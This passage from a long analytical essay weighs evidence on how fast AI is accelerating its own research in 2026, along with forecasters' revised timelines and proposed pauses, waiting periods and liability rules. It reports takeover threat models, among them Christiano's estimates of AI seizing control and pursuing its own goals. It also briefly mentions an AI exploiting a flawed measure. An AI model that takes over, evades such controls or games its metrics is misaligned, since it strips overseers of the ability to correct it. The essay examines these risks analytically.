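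The upper limit on the advantage is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on the values of β that Luuk chose. If an ordinary researcher's β were 0.01, the limit would be 90 instead of nine. In the model, a superintelligence also can't invent a quicker test, replace an experiment with a calculation, or run many tests at once. But the point about absolute speed is sound for anything that requires growing cells or building factories.

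It applies less well to AI research, as Luuk partly accepts by treating purely digital fields as an exception. Many AI experiments are just programs, though a large training run can take weeks or months. METR's findings suggest that waiting for experiments has not prevented a doubling of the pace, but they don't show whether it would prevent a tenfold increase. Luuk also classes anything that takes months or years as slow, so Cotra's one-year extrapolation would count as a slow takeoff.

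Luuk also simulated safeguards that make an agent wait for permission at certain points. In the digital setting, these cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Waiting slows the superintelligence proportionally more because it wastes almost no time on bad ideas.

### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made a different objection, that test scores greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. By Naam's reconstruction, the best models should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours by 1 September. He estimates the real figure at about 12 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.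 The extrapolated figure is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

Part of that gap comes from comparing the best models with those the companies' staff were using. When Naam matched the models, the gap shrank only to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He thinks tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real tasks are messy. He also finds the gap is widening, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

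Requiring 80% success makes the result sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of real requests are impossible because someone forgot to attach a file or grant access, even a perfect model succeeds only 75% of the time and misses the 80% standard at every task length. Naam discusses this objection in his essay. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If they reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, their success falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer. Many of their failures may then depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

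METR's assessment doesn't refute Naam, because it covers well-specified tasks and METR was uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. The poor results on judgement tasks in its November update support him. But his evidence is mainly about how capable AI is, while METR's is about how quickly it is improving. AI that fails at most long tasks can still double the pace of research if it does enough of the short ones. Naam also had little data on Anthropic, which he criticised for publishing less detail than OpenAI.

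### A jump or a bend

Anthropic's released models seem to show a jump. Mowshowitz grants that their scores could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out, because including them makes the trend line clearly steeper. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 times. People who follow only public models would therefore have missed some of the evidence, as Cotra feared in 2025.

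There may have been both a jump and a change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a step at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the step might be temporary. Leaked information indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models, so Anthropic may have used more compute on it than its trend would predict, and later models might return to a slower pace. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, which counts against this as an explanation for the whole year.

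The step was small by the standard that AI Impacts used for other technologies, under which even a moderate discontinuity equals ten years of progress at the previous rate. A model that makes eight months of progress in two is only six months ahead of its trend. Scores on Anthropic's index now rise about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose about 15 a year before. A ten-year jump would have been about 150 points at once, roughly five times what Anthropic's models gained in a year at the faster pace.

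The data show a speedup in progress, probably with a small step, but no discontinuity. Even the speedup is uncertain, since the lowest of METR's alternative estimates would leave almost none. If it is real, it matters as much for planning as a modest jump would, because at 1.9 times the old pace, progress that would have taken four years takes about 25 months.

It is too early to tell whether the curve is still bending. If one company's score rose at a steady 29 points a year while another's sped up throughout the year from a rate of 22 points a year to 36, both would gain 29 points, and halfway through they would be less than two points apart. That is about the gap dprkay found between pairs of models that appear to be versions of the same model. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present rate if better training caused the bend. They should rise faster as the models improve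 if AI's own research caused it, unless computing power runs short first.

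## Late 2026: shorter forecasts and the dispute over what to do now

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several well-known forecasters to revise their forecasts in November 2026. The team behind the *AI 2027* scenario did so within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather have AI at this level and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

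In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had still seen only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He and Eli Lifland had moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, so the new forecast was roughly the same as their original one.

### A speed-up that the model had almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

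Things with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't prove that the model was bad. METR's estimate could also be too high. But the forecasting group had modelled automated research in more detail than almost anyone, and it still misjudged the pace three months ahead. That supports the argument from ignorance's claim that nobody knows the route. It also weakens the argument's other claim, that the route will become clear early enough for people to act, because progress was faster than expected and METR's figures came out about a year after the acceleration began.

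The miss is also a reason to be careful with the new dates. The group used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
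| Run the old model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date is the least trustworthy. If the group ran the most aggressive version of its August model 10,000 times with different assumptions, fewer than 400 runs would match METR's estimate, and the forecast would rest entirely on those unusual runs. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong. The methods also rely on much of the same evidence, mostly from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

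One of the group's calculations assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. Here are three simple ways to continue from those two figures:

| How the trend continues every six months | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up rises by 0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| The speed-up grows by about 42% | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| The part of the speed-up above 1 grows 3.5-fold | 3.5 times | 9.6 times |

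All three fit the two figures perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift dates a lot. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50% likely, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own pace.

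### Christiano's two estimates

Paul Christiano had been the leading advocate of the view that takeoff would be gradual. In 2022 he gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. By November 2026 he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he gave much shorter forecasts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said he was speaking as a private citizen. The interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, contains two separate estimates:

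- There is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Patel's summary describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.
- The chance that AI actually takes over within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. It is significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

The one-third estimate assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% estimate allows for the possibility that people will, so dividing 10% by one third does not show that superintelligence would take over about 30% of the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a further figure, a 50% chance of a disastrous end if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can.

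Christiano had also given three public lectures in Toronto the week before. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

Mowshowitz thinks this is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. But Christiano's own standard for a gradual takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Superintelligence within a year would be hard to reconcile with that standard. If output went straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year, the takeoff would be fast, even if every new model was only slightly better than the last.

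His two main reasons for the change were METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

### Mathematics as a preview

The same results changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

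Toby Ord pointed out that AI was good at proving things but had shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or found new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and many care about a conjecture mainly because trying to settle it may produce new ideas. AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works better, whether or not anyone understands why. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, which a friend of his at an AI company thinks researchers could have invented two years earlier.

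Readers raised several objections, which he answered in Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

One reader used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His argument only requires AI to be good at AI research. If it makes as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, the models at the end of that year will be better at everything else too.

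Another reader, Cindy Wu, objected that AI research consists largely of deciding what to measure. An AI that improves its score on a bad measure may have learned to exploit it. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. This only partly answers the objection, because a model's error in predicting text is a poor guide to its test scores, and models had done badly when METR asked them to design new tests.

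Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared public data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. Patel concluded that AI could do the work of improving data, because most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which don't require experts in other fields. That seems right for early training, the only stage the study covers.

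### Why others expect it to take longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the main question is whether there will be a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds ways to do much more with a fixed stock of computers and data, and those gains speed up further gains until something like ten years of progress happens in six months. In a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Erdil's median date for AI that can do all human work was 2040.

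Erdil still expected substantial progress by the end of 2027, including AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

Patel had expected a fiercer argument. The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that civilisation needed a sensible plan but nobody had one. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it would later need China to sign a treaty. They disagreed about whether to pause now, because Erdil thought it was too early.

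That combination is reasonable. In the earlier invented example, preparing was worthwhile if a sudden path was more than 2.5% likely, and both men's estimates are far above that. A pause has much larger downsides than ordinary preparation. If those downsides are 30% as large as the harm a pause would prevent on the sudden path, a pause is worthwhile at Kokotajlo's estimate of 50% but not at Erdil's 20%.

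The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a much larger group, gave later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

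Three things suggest these dates are too late. The panel asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be long after AGI arrives. The members also answered in April and May, before most of the evidence that moved Christiano and Patel. Finally, their median forecasts for the length of task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half. METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

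The superforecasters had made a similar mistake before. The philosopher Dan Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Software tasks and competition problems are where AI improves fastest, so underestimating it there doesn't prove that it will soon be able to do every office job.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim concerns both the direction of change and its speed and scale. Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary things rarely happen, and he is broadly sympathetic to arguments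 that the change will be slower and more uneven. But he considers none of these arguments decisive, and the best ones don't dispute the direction.

If superintelligence takes 15 years instead of two, people have more time, but that doesn't mean they can ignore it. But the direction of AI progress alone doesn't justify treating it as an emergency. The case for pausing this year depends heavily on rapid progress, which Williams doubts.

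### Stopping work on algorithms

Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, until they could protect the algorithms from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano expected the security work to take months, possibly six to 12. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms.

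The proposal assumes that an intelligence explosion could begin soon and move too fast for companies to fix their security while it is happening. If a company slowed down at that point, someone who had stolen its methods could keep going. Pausing before the explosion begins would leave less to steal. Christiano admitted that his view was not widely held.

If companies pause work on algorithms for a year but keep building data centres, they could restart with four times as much computing for training. Progress could then be steeper than if they had never paused, as with the hardware overhang described earlier. The pause is worth it only if the security and safety work done in the meantime makes up for that risk.

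The AI 2027 group wanted stronger action. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and that the two countries should then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

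### Waiting between generations

Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a pause but wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. In a November essay, he suggested a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment.

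Lifland's group and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much time this would buy. Both used the AI 2027 group's models, so the figures share that group's assumptions:

| Length of wait | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
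| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would add about four months.

The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company does work that would take 50 days with the new one, so it loses only ten days. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses 30 days. The rule slows progress most when the step between models is large. It also gives evaluators 60 days to study a surprising model before the company uses it to build the next one. But a company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before. Lifland describes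 his estimate as generous because it assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement.

Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod" for the automation of AI research. Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb neutrons and can bring *k* below 1, which stops the chain reaction. A waiting period mainly makes each generation last longer, so if AI research is a runaway process, the waiting period will delay it but not stop it.

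The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and repeated that the driver should stop. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 50 needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, while a car at 85 needs almost nine tenths. A large slowdown can therefore be valuable even if the car keeps moving, but 14 days is probably too little to matter much except as practice.

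### Regulating automated research, and preparing to

Amodei would use the waiting period to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow this. He also says there is a broad spectrum between this and ordinary use of AI to write code, which makes it hard to know where a rule should begin.

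To be useful against a sudden change, a rule has to apply well before research is fully automated. If people still did the slowest 5% of the work and AI did everything else almost instantly, research could go 20 times as fast.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal the same day Amodei's essay appeared. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This assumes that a company can tell when it is approaching a threshold, which Anthropic had just found difficult.

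The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 assumes the least about suddenness. Its signatories, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, they wrote (Fortune, 2026). They wanted to shorten the lead time *L* so that governments could slow development quickly if they later decided to. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the companies wanted government help: none could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. The plan is sensible if the tools are ready in time, but countries may need years to agree on inspections,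 while an intelligence explosion would take only months.

### Who would pay for the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. A $5 million audit would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. Sacks thought such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

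The objection is strong against rules that cover every model but weaker against rules for frontier companies, which is how Amodei framed most of his proposals. A waiting period would also most hurt the company that gains most from using its own new models, which in late 2026 was arguably Anthropic. But lawmakers could still extend a narrow rule later, and a company that helps write the rule will know how to comply with it.

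In September, Sacks had said that companies were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability works well when harm is small enough for a court to measure and a company to pay for. Relying on it therefore assumes gradual change at least as much as Hanson's case for waiting did. A company can't compensate anyone after an AI takeover, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company that expects never to face one.

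Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, distrusted Amodei for almost the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company winning the race proposes it. His objection implies a need for outside regulation, which Sacks opposes. VandeHei and Allen wrote that by early December, Amodei's first essay was eleven weeks old and there were still no new laws.

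### A plan that works on either date

Mowshowitz proposed a test for plans that doesn't require settling which forecast is right. A plan fails if it assumes that the decisive events will come after 2027, or if it assumes that they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

The test is sound advice for a whole set of preparations, but too strict for a single one. Suppose a government can choose among three plans. The numbers are units of harm prevented:

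| Plan | Decisive events in 2027 | Decisive events later |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 50 | 0 |
| Slow plan | 0 | 60 |
| Mixed plan | 25 | 45 |

Only the mixed plan passes the test. It also prevents the most harm on average if the chance of decisive events in 2027 is between about 38% and 64%. If the chance is 20%, the slow plan prevents 48 units on average and the mixed plan 41, so someone with odds like Erdil's could reasonably choose a plan that fails the test. The test is most useful to people who, like Mowshowitz, give the early date a nearly even chance, or who have no idea which forecast to believe. A government can also pass the test by combining measures, if it has enough staff and money for both.

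Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, the only way to meet the first half of his test is to make sure nobody builds it that year. The 60-day wait helps a little, and the agency's power to lengthen it would help more if the agency existed in time, but relying on liability would fail completely.

Christiano's pause does better on this test. Security is worth having whether superintelligence arrives in one year or 15, and the pause ends when the security is good enough. The longer pause that Lifland wants is more likely to fail the second half of the test, because it would last until researchers know with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely. If three uneventful years passed without an answer, companies and governments would have to keep giving up the benefits of better AI because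 of a danger that many of their shareholders and voters no longer believed in.
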